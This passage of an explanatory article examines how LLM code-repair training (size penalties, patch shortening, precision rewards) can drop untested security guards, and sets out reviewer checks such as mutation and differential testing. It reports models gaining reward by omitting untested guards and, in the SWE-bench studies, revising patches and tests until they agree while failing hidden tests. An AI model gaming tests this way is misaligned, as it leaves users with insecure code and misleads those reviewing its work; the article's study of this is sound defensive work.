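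Zhan and colleagues saw a similar rise when they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on test results. Its average edit to the training programs grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. On a separate set of bugs, however, its average edit shrank slightly, from 15.3 lines before training to 13.8 after. Edits also became shorter in a 9-billion-parameter model, and only slightly longer in a 27-billion-parameter one. Training on tests alone doesn't always make edits larger, but it doesn't reward a model for keeping them small.

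### A size penalty with a ceiling and no floor

Ke and colleagues call their remedy PRepair. The model first inserts bugs into working programs, so the original program shows how small a repair can be. It writes 32 faulty versions of each program, and the researchers keep four that differ as much as possible from one another. They then train the model to repair these versions with edit-aware GRPO (EA-GRPO), whose reward includes a penalty for edit size. In their chosen setting, the penalty applies only if at least 80% of the attempts at a bug pass, and it never exceeds 0.05.

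Even this small penalty can reward a model for dropping a guard. If omitting the guard shrinks a patch from one standard deviation above the average size to one below, the model earns more reward on average unless the tests catch the omission at least 2.3% of the time.

To measure precise repair, Ke and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if it passes every test and its edit cost is at most p times that of the reference patch. If c of n attempts succeed, the chance of finding at least one success among k of them, picked at random, is:

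- fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For a single attempt, the formula reduces to c/n.

This metric sets a maximum size but no minimum. In the file-download example, the smallest correct patch, {B, C, D}, has six lines. The unsafe patch {A, C} has four lines and passes the tests, so it counts as a precise repair at p = 1. The full eight-line patch is safe, but it counts as a precise repair only when p reaches about 1.33.

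The table shows Ke and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with one attempt at each bug:

| Version of the model | Python: passes | Python: passes within reference size | Verilog: passes | Verilog: passes within reference size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Untrained, asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on tests alone | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
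| Trained with the size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Here the size penalty made edits much smaller without lowering the pass rate. The result was less clear for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Its pass rate on Python bugs was 79.1% with the penalty and 80.5% without. Given ten attempts at each bug, it solved 81.1% with the penalty, compared with 86.5% before any training. The penalised model seems to have kept giving similar answers.

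A stronger penalty also worked less well. When Ke and colleagues raised the maximum penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model, its Python pass rate fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. The share of all attempts that passed and stayed within the reference size fell from 81.6% to 77.9%. The test set has only 164 bugs, so these differences are uncertain, but there is no sign that the stronger penalty produced more small repairs.

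### Shrinking a finished patch

RECAP, the tool by Luo and colleagues that shortened 1,300 passing patches and broke 93 of them, works on finished repairs. It gives a 27-billion-parameter model the issue, the surrounding code and another system's patch, and the model writes a shorter patch. There is usually plenty to remove. When Luo and colleagues compared successful patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own, the median system had changed 122% more lines, although some of the extra lines were in test files and scripts that the systems had left behind.

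The 93 losses were unevenly spread across the four systems whose patches RECAP shortened:

| System | Passing patches | Broken by shortening | Failing patches repaired by shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | 354 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 19 | 23 |

Agentless's original patches were the shortest, with 18% more changed lines than the developers' patches, and shortening broke 10.6% of them. SWE-agent's were by far the longest, with 691% more changed lines, and shortening broke 5.7%. Shorter patches may break more often because they have fewer unnecessary lines to remove, but four systems are too few to be sure.

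In another mode, a language model first judges whether a patch is safe to shorten. This reduced the number of broken patches from 93 to 74, but also reduced the number of repaired ones from 121 to 107.

The tool's training shows that a model can learn to cut too much. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate examples of long patches turned into short ones. Before shortening, 1,300 patches passed. When the model had only this first stage of training, 1,103 passed after shortening, compared with 1,172 for the same model with no training. A second stage trained the model to prefer one patch over another, and with both stages 1,328 passed.

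Luo and colleagues say the second stage taught the model restraint by contrasting good patches with ones that cut too much. But they also describe the rejected patches as larger than the developers' patches, so it isn't clear why the second stage helped. The preferred patches were the developers' own, so the model may simply have learned to write patches more like those.

Some of the training examples could also encourage the model to remove guards. Luo and colleagues created long patches for it to shorten by having GPT-5.2 pad developers' patches in ways typical of language models, such as adding case-by-case checks and handling edge cases explicitly. These checks may well be unnecessary in the padded patches, but a guard that a new patch needs can look just like them if no test covers it.

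After shortening, the patches had on average 4% more changed lines than the developers' patches for the same issues, but 40% fewer net lines. Some of the difference is probably unneeded comments or clumsy code, but the benchmark's tests can't show whether any of it was guards they don't exercise.

### Paying only for lines that the tests need

Both methods reward small patches or teach models to write them. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan and colleagues argue that size is a poor target because it is only weakly related to correctness. They found correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 between patch size and passing, based on 16 attempts at each training bug by two untrained models, so size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in passing.

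Their bugs come from PDB, the Precise Debugging Benchmark, which several of the same researchers helped to build. It inserts single-line faults into Python programs with known solutions. Because the fault is known, the benchmark can measure both whether the program passes and what share of the edited lines were necessary (precision). GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, passed 76% of the tasks, but only 40% of the lines it edited were necessary.

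*PreciseCoder* turns this measure into a reward, in four steps:

1. It matches each block of the model's edit to a fault that the reference patch repairs.
2. It takes the reference patch, replaces the repair of one fault with the model's block, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has repaired that fault.
3. It searches for the smallest part of the block that still makes the tests pass. These are the needed lines, up to a limit slightly above the length of the reference repair.
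4. It calculates precision, which is needed lines divided by all edited lines, and recall, which is repaired faults divided by all faults.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is called F₁. It is high only when both are high. The reward is:

- reward = 2/3 × pass + 1/3 × F₁

Zhan and colleagues set a program's recall to 1 if it passes every test, reasoning that it must have repaired every inserted fault. This is true only if the tests detect every fault.

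The third step resembles delta debugging, and it has the same weakness, because a line counts as needed only if some test fails without it. Take the version of the bank's withdrawal function that never had a guard. A careful programmer replaces `>` with `>=` and adds the three-line guard. If a replaced line counts as one edit, the tests need one line out of four:

- precision = 1/4 = 0.25
- F₁ = (2 × 0.25 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4
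- reward = 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8

The same fix without the guard would score 1. This scoring improves on Zhu and colleagues' formula, which ranked the guarded version below a failing patch, but the model still gets a lower reward for adding an untested guard.

The score protects existing guards better than new ones. If a patch deletes a guard the function already has, those three deletions also count as unneeded edits, and the patch again scores 0.8.

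Zhan and colleagues standardise the two parts of the reward separately within each group of attempts before combining them. In 51% of the groups in one training run, every attempt passed, so their rewards differed only because of F₁. In such a group, a patch with an untested guard always ranks below the same patch without it.

In one comparison, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on passing and recall, leaving precision out. It edited 3.8 lines on average instead of 13.8, and passed 57.2% of the tasks, the highest rate of any reward they tried. A rewritten function may score low under this reward because its blocks are hard to match with the faults, whereas a local repair is easy to match with the reference patch. This was apparently a single run, but it shows that a reward can make edits much shorter without penalising size.

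### Reading the results

Zhan and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them on 1,205 new PDB bugs. They also asked the models to repair 1,512 programs that were already correct. The damage rate is the share of these programs that failed their tests afterwards.

| Model and training | Bugs: passes | Bugs: edited lines | Correct programs: left unchanged | Correct programs: damage rate |
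|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Untrained | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Tests alone | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| RECAP | 38.1% | 2.9 | 39.6% | 18.2% |
| EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 3.7 | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| **9 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Untrained | 41.2% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| Tests alone | 63.9% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
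| RECAP | 47.6% | 2.7 | 44.1% | 15.7% |
| EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| **27 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Untrained | 72.9% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| Tests alone | 76.3% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 2.7 | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

PreciseCoder passes about as many tasks as training on tests alone, and edits about three lines instead of 8 to 14. The results for the two smaller models are averages of three runs. The 27-billion-parameter model had only one run, so PreciseCoder's three-point lead in pass rate on that model may be partly luck.

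Zhan and colleagues conclude that optimising for size reduces correctness, citing RECAP's fall in pass rate from 55.1% to 38.1% at 4 billion parameters. The comparison is misleading because they applied RECAP to patches from the untrained model, which passed 36.5%. Shortening those patches therefore raised the pass rate by 1.6 points, and by 6.4 points at 9 billion parameters. They also used only RECAP's imitation stage, because the second stage brought no improvement in their setting.

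EA-GRPO is a fairer test of a size penalty because it starts from the same model and uses the same data as training on tests alone. Its pass rate was 1.8 points lower than with training on tests alone at 4 billion parameters and 4.6 lower at 9 billion, but 1.0 higher at 27 billion. The smallest and largest differences could be due to chance. A size penalty may therefore reduce correctness in weaker models, but these results show no sign of that in the strongest one.

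Neither outcome shows whether guards were dropped. A lower pass rate can come from a bad diagnosis, a half-finished repair or any other mistake that a test detects, and dropping an untested guard doesn't lower it.

The method also worked on bugs unlike those in its training. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model resolved 32.7% of the issues, compared with 28.1% after training on tests alone and 27.1% with EA-GRPO. Its successful patches were on average 29% larger than the developers', compared with 58% larger after training on tests alone and 37% larger with EA-GRPO. It is mildly reassuring that none of these averages fell below the developers' patch size, but individual patches could still be too small and leave out necessary lines.

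### Damage to correct programs

The damage rate comes closer to measuring lost behaviour, because a correct program needs no repair and can only be made worse. At 27 billion parameters, the model trained with a size penalty broke 16.6% of the correct programs, compared with 12.6% for the model trained on tests alone and 15.5% for the untrained one. The four-point gap between the two trained models is about 60 programs.

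This is surprising because the penalised model left far more programs unchanged. If an unchanged program always passes, we can work out how often each model did damage when it made a change:

- size penalty: 16.6 / (100 − 44.4) = 30%
- tests alone: 12.6 / (100 − 26.9) = 17%

The smaller models show the same pattern, with 33% against 22% at 4 billion parameters and 25% against 16% at 9 billion.

The penalised models' results have a simpler explanation than deleted guards. A model trained on tests alone often rewrites correct code into other correct code, and these harmless edits lower the share of changed programs that it breaks. A penalised model learns to skip them. Most of its remaining edits are probably attempts to fix a bug that isn't there, and such an attempt usually changes what the program does. PreciseCoder shows a similar pattern at 9 billion parameters, where it broke 24% of the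 programs it changed, with an average edit of only 1.1 lines. An edit that short could remove a check or swap an operator, and Zhan and colleagues did not sort the damage by kind.

The damage rate also depends heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt told the model to debug the program and labelled it "Buggy code", although the program was correct. Zhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to check for bugs first and return the program unchanged if it found none. This cut the untrained 27-billion-parameter model's damage rate from 15.5% to 7.1%, a bigger improvement than any training method had achieved at that size. At 9 billion parameters, the size-penalised model now did less damage than the one trained on tests alone (8.9% against 10.1%), but at 4 billion it still did more.

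Training on correct programs helps too. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 of them to the training data and rewarded the model for passing the tests and changing as few lines as possible. A size penalty is safe on these programs because they are known to need no changes, and any deletion counts against the model. The damage rate fell to 7.9% for both smaller models, but they repaired fewer real bugs than the models trained on tests alone, by 4.5 and 2.6 points.

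Zhan and colleagues applied the developers' fix to real projects before the coding agent began work, so there was nothing left to repair. The 27-billion-parameter model without further training broke 11.0% of the projects, the model trained on tests alone broke 13.1%, and PreciseCoder broke 8.9%.

### Asking a model for small edits

An instruction takes fewer resources than training, but its effects are less predictable. Zhu and colleagues found that asking models to keep the original code made edits smaller in all 50 model configurations they tried. When Ke and colleagues added a similar sentence to their prompt for repairing Verilog bugs, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, while that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 56.7% to 68.0%. Both models made more repairs that were no larger than the reference fix.

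In Luo and colleagues' survey of 28 repair systems, systems explicitly told to make small patches changed 209% more lines than the developers did, and those without this instruction changed 191% more. The systems also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the instruction was useless. Teams may have added it because their systems' patches were too long.

A trained model's reasoning can act as a more detailed instruction for another model. Zhan and colleagues copied the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model's written reasoning about each bug into the prompt of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. Sol's precision, the share of its edited lines that the repair needed, rose by 4.6 percentage points to 66.1%, and its pass rate rose by 1.2 points. The precision gain may not depend on PreciseCoder's reward. When they gave Qwen3.6-27B reasoning from a model trained with EA-GRPO,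 its precision rose by 11.1 points, about as much as with PreciseCoder's reasoning.

### The Ponytail benchmarks

The best-known instruction to write less code is probably Ponytail, a skill, or file of instructions that a coding agent loads before it starts work. An agent using Ponytail is supposed to check first whether the code needs to exist, then whether the language, the browser or an installed library already provides it, and only then write the minimum that works. According to InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge*, Ponytail gained more than 82,000 stars on GitHub after its release on 12 June 2026.

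The project first claimed to reduce code by 80% to 94%. The claim came from five small tasks, such as validating an email address or adding up a column in a file, which three Claude models attempted ten times. The median line counts that Ponytail published, apparently totals for the five tasks, fit the claim:

| Model | Without the skill | With the skill | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 518 | 39 | 92% |
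| Sonnet | 693 | 44 | 94% |
| Opus | 256 | 51 | 80% |

Colin Eberhardt, chief technology officer of the software company Scott Logic, reran the benchmark with Haiku and found a flaw. Without the skill, the model behaved like a chatbot and often offered several solutions to the same task, and the benchmark counted the lines in all of them. He tried replacing the skill with short instructions, adding one at a time:

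| Instructions | Average lines |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Give one example and no commentary | 16 |
| The same, plus "Follow YAGNI principles" | 10.4 |
| Ponytail | 8.25 |
| One example, YAGNI and one-line solutions | 6.9 |

Eberhardt reports that he beat Ponytail by adding "Follow YAGNI principles, and one-liner solutions" to a request for a single example. YAGNI stands for "you ain't gonna need it", a programmers' rule from the 1990s against writing code before anyone needs it. The request for a single example accounts for about nine-tenths of the total reduction. Ponytail's 8.25 lines are 48% fewer than the 16 that remained after that request.

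After a contributor raised the same objection, the project's author built a better benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added twelve features to an existing web application, with four runs of each, using Haiku 4.5. The benchmark counted lines in the resulting diff, so extra explanations no longer mattered. It also had a separate set of adversarial safety tests. Ponytail reports these results in its README, the introductory page of the project:

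| Instructions | Reduction in lines | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Caveman, a skill that makes the model's prose terse | 20% | 100% |
| "YAGNI + one-liners" | 33% | 95% |
| Ponytail | 54% | 100% |

The new average is close to the 48% from Eberhardt's figures. The largest reductions came from using built-in browser features. For example, a date picker shrank from 404 lines to 23 because the agent used the browser's own date field instead of building one.

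According to the README, the short prompt scored 95% because it dropped one safety guard. The README doesn't name the guard or the task, or give the number of safety runs. A score of 95% could mean one failure in 20 runs, and if the two prompts were equally safe, a single failure would be equally likely with either. The instruction to write less may plausibly have removed a needed line, but the result is weak evidence that the short prompt is less safe than Ponytail. Eberhardt's test measured length and correctness but not security, so it can't show which prompt is safer.

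If the difference is real, size alone doesn't explain it, since Ponytail removed more code than the short prompt and kept its guards. Ponytail's rules forbid cutting input validation, error handling or security, while the short prompt has no such exception. This seems sensible, but it works only when the agent recognises that a line is there for security. The Debian maintainer who removed line 247 from OpenSSL thought he was dealing with a debugging problem, so a rule against cutting security code might not have stopped him.

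In October 2026, the project published results for a new version, Ponytail 5, with which the agent wrote 47% as many lines as it did without the skill. The project also reports that 98% of risky logic came with a test, compared with 68% without the skill, and that the agent's own tests caught 66% of deliberately inserted bugs, compared with 46%. If the test figures hold up, they matter more for security than the line count, because a guard with a test is much harder to remove by accident in a later change.

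The new benchmark lists six security tasks: SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query), path traversal (the attack on the file-download function), forged login tokens, rate limiting, malformed rows in a data file, and caching. According to Ponytail, version 5 passed all 30 runs. That is a good result, but the project tested its own product, and 30 runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. An agent that left out a guard in 5% of runs would have a 21% chance of passing all 30.

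## How to check one patch for lost lines

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a patch needs to know whether that patch has lost a line the program needs, which an average over thousands of repairs can't show. The five checks below are ordered from quickest to slowest. Reading the diff and the project's history takes minutes, the time to rerun the tests depends on the test suite, and a search for new inputs can continue indefinitely.

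### 1. List every removed line and every bypass

The reviewer first lists each line that the patch removes. A line that seems only to have moved stays on the list until the reviewer finds it in its new place, along with any condition that used to surround it. The OpenSSH rewrite moved code in this way and lost the guard around it.

A patch can also leave a check in the file but stop it from working, so the list should include:

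- an early `return` or `exit` above existing code
- a condition that can now only be true or only be false, such as the one after `real = BASE`
- a new condition around an old check
- an error that the program now catches and ignores
- a test that the patch deletes, skips or loosens, for example by checking only the exit code

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* gives an example of a patch that put a new condition around an old check. SymPy, a Python mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a bug made it reject ordinary points too when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The developers corrected the condition that detects imaginary numbers. CodeStory, a coding agent, instead put `if evaluate:` above the check, so SymPy accepted every point when the setting was off, including those with imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch passed the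 benchmark's tests.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's patch for Django, a website framework, that ignores an error. Django's administration pages were supposed to display certain values as JSON, a common text format. The patch converts each value to JSON, and if the conversion fails, it catches the error and displays the placeholder for an empty field. A value that isn't valid JSON would therefore look as if it didn't exist, but the developers' test expects the page to show it.

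A list of removals and bypasses shows deleted and disabled code, but not a guard that the patch should have added. But if a person or a tool shortened the patch, the reviewer can compare the final version with the longer draft and add the missing lines to the list. The list is finished when every item has a reason that relates to the bug, and passing tests do not count as such a reason.

### 2. Trace each removed line to the change that added it

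Git, the most widely used version-control system, stores every past change to a project with its author, date and message. Two commands help to find where a removed line came from:

```
git blame PATCH^ -- bank.py
git log -S "amount <= 0" -- bank.py
```

`PATCH` stands for the patch's identifier, and `^` means the version just before it. For each line in that version, `git blame` shows the last change that touched it, which may only have altered the spacing. `git log -S` lists the changes that altered how often the quoted text appears in the file. The oldest usually introduced the line.

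The reviewer then reads the message and any bug report it links to. A CVE number, a security advisory, thanks to an outside researcher or a test with hostile input suggests a security fix. Lines from such a fix should count as needed until somebody shows that other code now has the same effect. Passing tests can't show this, because security fixes often come without a test. A message that doesn't mention security doesn't rule out a security fix, since developers sometimes describe one vaguely to avoid alerting attackers before users have updated.

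In the OpenSSH case, tracing the history of the two guard lines would have led to the 2006 security fix. History would probably have been less useful for line 247 of OpenSSL. That line did the basic work of its function, so there may have been no earlier security fix behind it.

The search can stop at the change that introduced the condition if the condition's purpose is clear there. Sometimes the history only goes back to a first version that somebody imported whole, with no explanation. The condition's purpose is then unknown, which is a reason to compare the program's behaviour with and without it.

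### 3. Delete each part of the patch and rerun the tests

Next, the reviewer checks the lines that the patch adds by removing one statement at a time, with anything indented beneath it, and rerunning the tests. The suite protects the statement if a test fails, but if every test passes, the suite has a gap, and the right response is to write a test rather than drop the line. Zhan and colleagues use similar deletions in a reward for training models, but they count a line as unneeded if the tests pass without it.

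It is better to delete a whole guard at once, because taking out one of its lines often just breaks the program. Removing the four parts of the eight-line file-download fix one at a time gives these results:

| Part removed | Test that fails | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A, refuse two dots | none | B also refuses `../secret` |
| B, refuse paths outside the folder | none | no test requests an absolute path |
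| C, report missing files | `missing.pdf` | the suite covers this part |
| D, log the download | none | no test reads the log |

A test that requests `/etc/passwd` would catch the deletion of B, and a test that reads the log would catch the deletion of D. No new test would be useful for A, because B refuses everything outside the folder that A refuses. But the `../secret` test fails if both A and B are deleted, so a deletion that passes the tests by itself may be unsafe in combination with another.

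This is a small case of mutation testing, which measures how good a test suite is. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a deleted statement or a `>` in place of `>=`. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it and "survives" if every test passes. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, which is one in four for the table above.

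Mutation testing finds gaps in tests that code coverage, the share of lines the tests run, misses. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that creates an empty buffer, copies data into it and returns it. The tests run every line but never check the buffer's contents, so they still pass after a tool deletes the copying step. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) examines whole functions that tests run but don't check.

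Tests can easily miss the removal of a guard. Hill (2026) reports in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* that he could delete 75 of the 112 refusals in a verification program he had written, one at a time, without any test failing.

Google runs mutation testing during code review. According to Petrović and colleagues, its system mutates only lines that the patch adds or modifies and that at least one test runs. It then shows the author and reviewers up to seven surviving mutants for each file in the patch. At first, developers considered 85% of these mutants unproductive, meaning that a test to kill them would not improve the suite. For example, a mutant might change how much memory a list reserves in advance. Filters built on the developers' feedback raised the productive share from 15% to 89%.

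One of the filters skips log statements, so Google's system would not report that part D has no test. Skipping them makes sense for debugging messages, but a record of who downloaded which file may be a security requirement. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), the system also makes only one mutant per line and picks at random among the surviving mutants, so it may never show a reviewer the mutant that matters. Trying every statement is practical for a single short patch.

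This check can't find a line that isn't in the patch. It is complete when each deletion that the tests didn't catch has led to a new test or a written reason for not adding one.

### 4. Restore removed lines and compare the two versions

To check lines that the patch removed, the reviewer puts them back, keeps the rest of the patch, and reruns the tests. All three tests still pass with the three-line guard restored to the bank's withdrawal function, so the fix didn't need the deletion and the guard can stay. The overflow check in libtiff is harder to deal with because restoring it makes the original test fail again. The check needs correcting, and someone must first find out which inputs it correctly rejected.

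Differential testing helps find lost lines. It runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for different results. The tester doesn't need to know the correct results in advance, because each difference shows something the removed lines did.

The inputs can come from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. A fuzzer usually looks for crashes, but a lost guard often doesn't cause one. Without the guard, a withdrawal of minus 50 returns `True` without crashing. Comparing the outputs of the two versions reveals the loss, because the version with the guard returns `False`. If the fuzzer picks amounts between −1,000 and 1,000, about half of them reveal the difference. Rare conditions are much harder to hit. If a guard rejects only one value of a 32-bit number, a purely random search would need about four billion attempts on average to find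 that value. Many fuzzers improve on this by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them further.

#### Tests written by language models

A language model can read the diff and write tests that target the changed lines. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that does this for Python projects. The tool counts a difference if the two versions give different outputs, if only one of them stops with an error, or if both stop with different types of error. It ignores details such as timestamps and reruns each test to exclude results that vary by chance.

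To judge whether it has tested enough, DiffTestGen uses a measure called union coverage:

- union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) ÷ (changed lines in both versions)

Including the old version matters because deleted lines exist only there. The withdrawal patch changes four lines of the old version and one of the new. The bank's three tests run two of the four old lines and the one new line, so their union coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Coverage of the new version alone would be 100%. The tests miss the two old lines that log and refuse a bad amount, which a test can run only by trying to withdraw zero or less.

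DiffTestGen found a difference in behaviour for 78.2% of 463 code changes, taking an average of about 16 minutes and costing about four cents per change. Most code changes are supposed to alter what the program does, so this figure is not a bug detection rate. A further step is still needed to separate the intended differences from the mistakes.

In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) presents Testora, a tool that gives a language model a difference in behaviour along with the title, description and discussion of the code change, and asks whether the difference fits the stated purpose. Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and considered 139 of them intended. Testora found 60% of the unintended ones, and 58% of its warnings were correct.

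Testora is not ideal for finding lost guards. It dismisses a difference if the model classifies the input as breaking the function's documented rules, and many guards exist to handle such input. It also discards any test on which both versions stop with an error, even if one rejected the input cleanly and the other failed later for a different reason. It still detects some lost guards. In SciPy, a scientific library, it detected that a statistical test for comparing samples no longer raised an error when given only one sample. A reviewer worried about guards should still look at the differences on invalid input before a classifier discards them.

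*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) has the model write down the purpose of a change as conditions that a computer can check. These cover both what should change and what should stay the same. One code change was meant to make a library accept local file addresses, which begin with `file://`. PatchGuru wrote a condition for that and then broadened it to include `FILE://`, which should also work. The new code rejected `FILE://`, a bug nobody had reported.

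Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, connect this approach with mutation testing. One of their two methods treats a proposed change as a mutant of the previous version and has a model write tests to kill it, meaning tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Tests that do this go through automatic filters, and any that still look serious go to an engineer.

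The table shows how many of each tool's warnings pointed to real problems:

| Tool | Warnings | Real problems | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffTestGen with Testora's classifier | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| PatchGuru | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| Testora, in the PatchGuru study | not given | 7 | 32% |
| Meta's tools | 41 | 8 | 20% |

The rows are not directly comparable. PatchGuru's figures come from 400 code changes, and 7 of its 24 real problems were errors in documentation. DiffTestGen's figures come from the 70 changes for which neither Testora nor a version of it with more tests had found any difference. Meta ran its tools on changes it considered risky, and four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures. Testora's share of correct warnings was much lower in the PatchGuru study than in Pradel's own study, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on the code under test.

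The number of problems the tools miss is harder to determine, because the total is unknown. Le-Cong and colleagues estimated it by inserting artificial faults. PatchGuru's conditions detected 70% of these, the projects' existing tests 58%, and the two together 81%. None of the studies reports a separate rate for lost guards.

Generated tests can also do harm if their expected results come from the patched program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes a fault that reversed a check for a missing component, so that an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. That test passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes it. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that encoded a fault as correct behaviour expected an error, so a reviewer should read tests that expect errors with particular care.

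DiffTestGen stops differential testing when union coverage reaches 100% or another round of tests fails to raise it. This is a sensible minimum, but tests can run every changed line and still not include the inputs that would reveal a difference in behaviour. How much longer to continue depends on the testing budget.

### 5. Attack the fix

Checking a security fix also means writing down what the attacker wants and listing the ways to get it, because replaying the original exploit shows only that this particular attack no longer works. For the download function, the attacker wants a file from outside the folder. A path can leave the folder by going up with two dots, starting from the root of the disk, or following a link. Testing each one takes a single request and a minute.

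The ordinary functional tests should run alongside the attacks, because a patch that switches off a feature will resist every attack on that feature. GenProg's patch for nullhttpd did this by disabling POST requests.

For programs in C or C++, the attacks should also run under a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that stops a program when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Without one, a program can write a few bytes too far and still finish normally. The checker only examines code that runs, so it misses errors that the inputs don't trigger.

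A static checker reads the code without running it. Some can follow a value from a web request to the place where the program opens a file, and warn if nothing checks it on the way. Static checkers also produce false alarms and may accept a weak check. Reviewers usually need only compare the warnings from before and after the patch and look into the new ones. Silencing a warning isn't a reason to delete a line, as Debian's change to OpenSSL showed.

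This check is finished when every route on the list fails, the functional tests pass and the checkers report no important new problems, though it can't find a route that nobody thought of.

### Which check exposes the absolute path

The four-line download patch, {A, C}, passes all three tests but leaves absolute paths open. Here is what each check reveals:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| List removals and bypasses | the patch only adds lines |
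| Trace the history | nothing to trace |
| Delete each part | a test fails without A, and another without C |
| Compare with the program before the fix | both versions send `/etc/passwd` |
| Compare with the eight-line draft | the patch sends `/etc/passwd`, the draft refuses it |
| Attack by each route | the patch sends `/etc/passwd` |

The deletion check is misleading here. The tests kill both mutants of the four-line patch but only one in four for the safer eight-line version. Delta debugging stops when removing any remaining edit would make a test fail, so a patch it has shortened will always do well on this check, provided the check deletes the same pieces that delta debugging tried to remove. A high mutation score is therefore poor evidence for a patch already minimised against the same tests.

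Comparing the patched program with the original doesn't help either, because both have the hole. Le-Cong and colleagues point out that such a comparison can't reveal a change that should have happened but didn't. PatchGuru's written conditions could reveal the hole if the description says to refuse every file outside the folder, but probably not if it only mentions two dots.

If the eight-line draft still exists, listing its lines that are missing from the final patch shows that B was removed. Testing both versions on random file names would also find the hole, even if none of the names belonged to a real file. For a name like `/abc`, the four-line patch returns 404 because there is no such file, while the draft returns 403 because the path is outside the folder. If each character is chosen at random from the 95 printable ones, about one name in 95 begins with a slash, so 300 random names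 have a 96% chance of including at least one.

A reviewer who doesn't have the draft can find the hole only by trying the attack, and must first think of using a path that starts from the root. It therefore helps to list the different ways out of the folder, not just variations on `../secret`.

### What extra tests have found in accepted patches

These checks are worth the effort only if accepted patches often contain mistakes that more testing would reveal. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often this happens when a language model writes the tests as well as the patch. They generated a patch and a test from the description of each of 449 SWE-bench Verified issues, then ran the developers' tests, which the model had not seen.

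With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Both models are old, so the rates may be lower for current ones.

When Claude's first patch failed the generated test, letting the model change the patch or the test until they agreed made matters worse. This produced 22 more passing patches, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Telling the model only whether the test had passed, without showing it the test, didn't solve the problem, as 13 of 18 patches then failed. A patch revised many times against the same tests is therefore more suspect than one that passed the first time.

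Ahmed and colleagues also found that low test coverage of the changed lines may be a warning sign. The generated test typically ran every changed line in Claude's patches that also passed the hidden tests, but a median of less than 80% of the changed lines in those that failed them. Coverage is easy to measure, so a reviewer could use it to decide which patches to examine first.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined 877 accepted patches by three coding agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran each project's whole suite, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They also generated tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently. The two methods had only 45 flagged patches in common. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026),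 an audit of such studies, therefore treats the methods as complementary. Running the whole suite takes much less work, so it should come first.

Few of the differences came from missing code. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and traced 4 of the differences to a change the developers made and the agent left out. In 21 cases, the agent had changed something extra. The study didn't test whether these proportions change when a model is rewarded for shorter patches. Bypassed checks may also fall into another category, since the SymPy patch left the check in place and added a condition.

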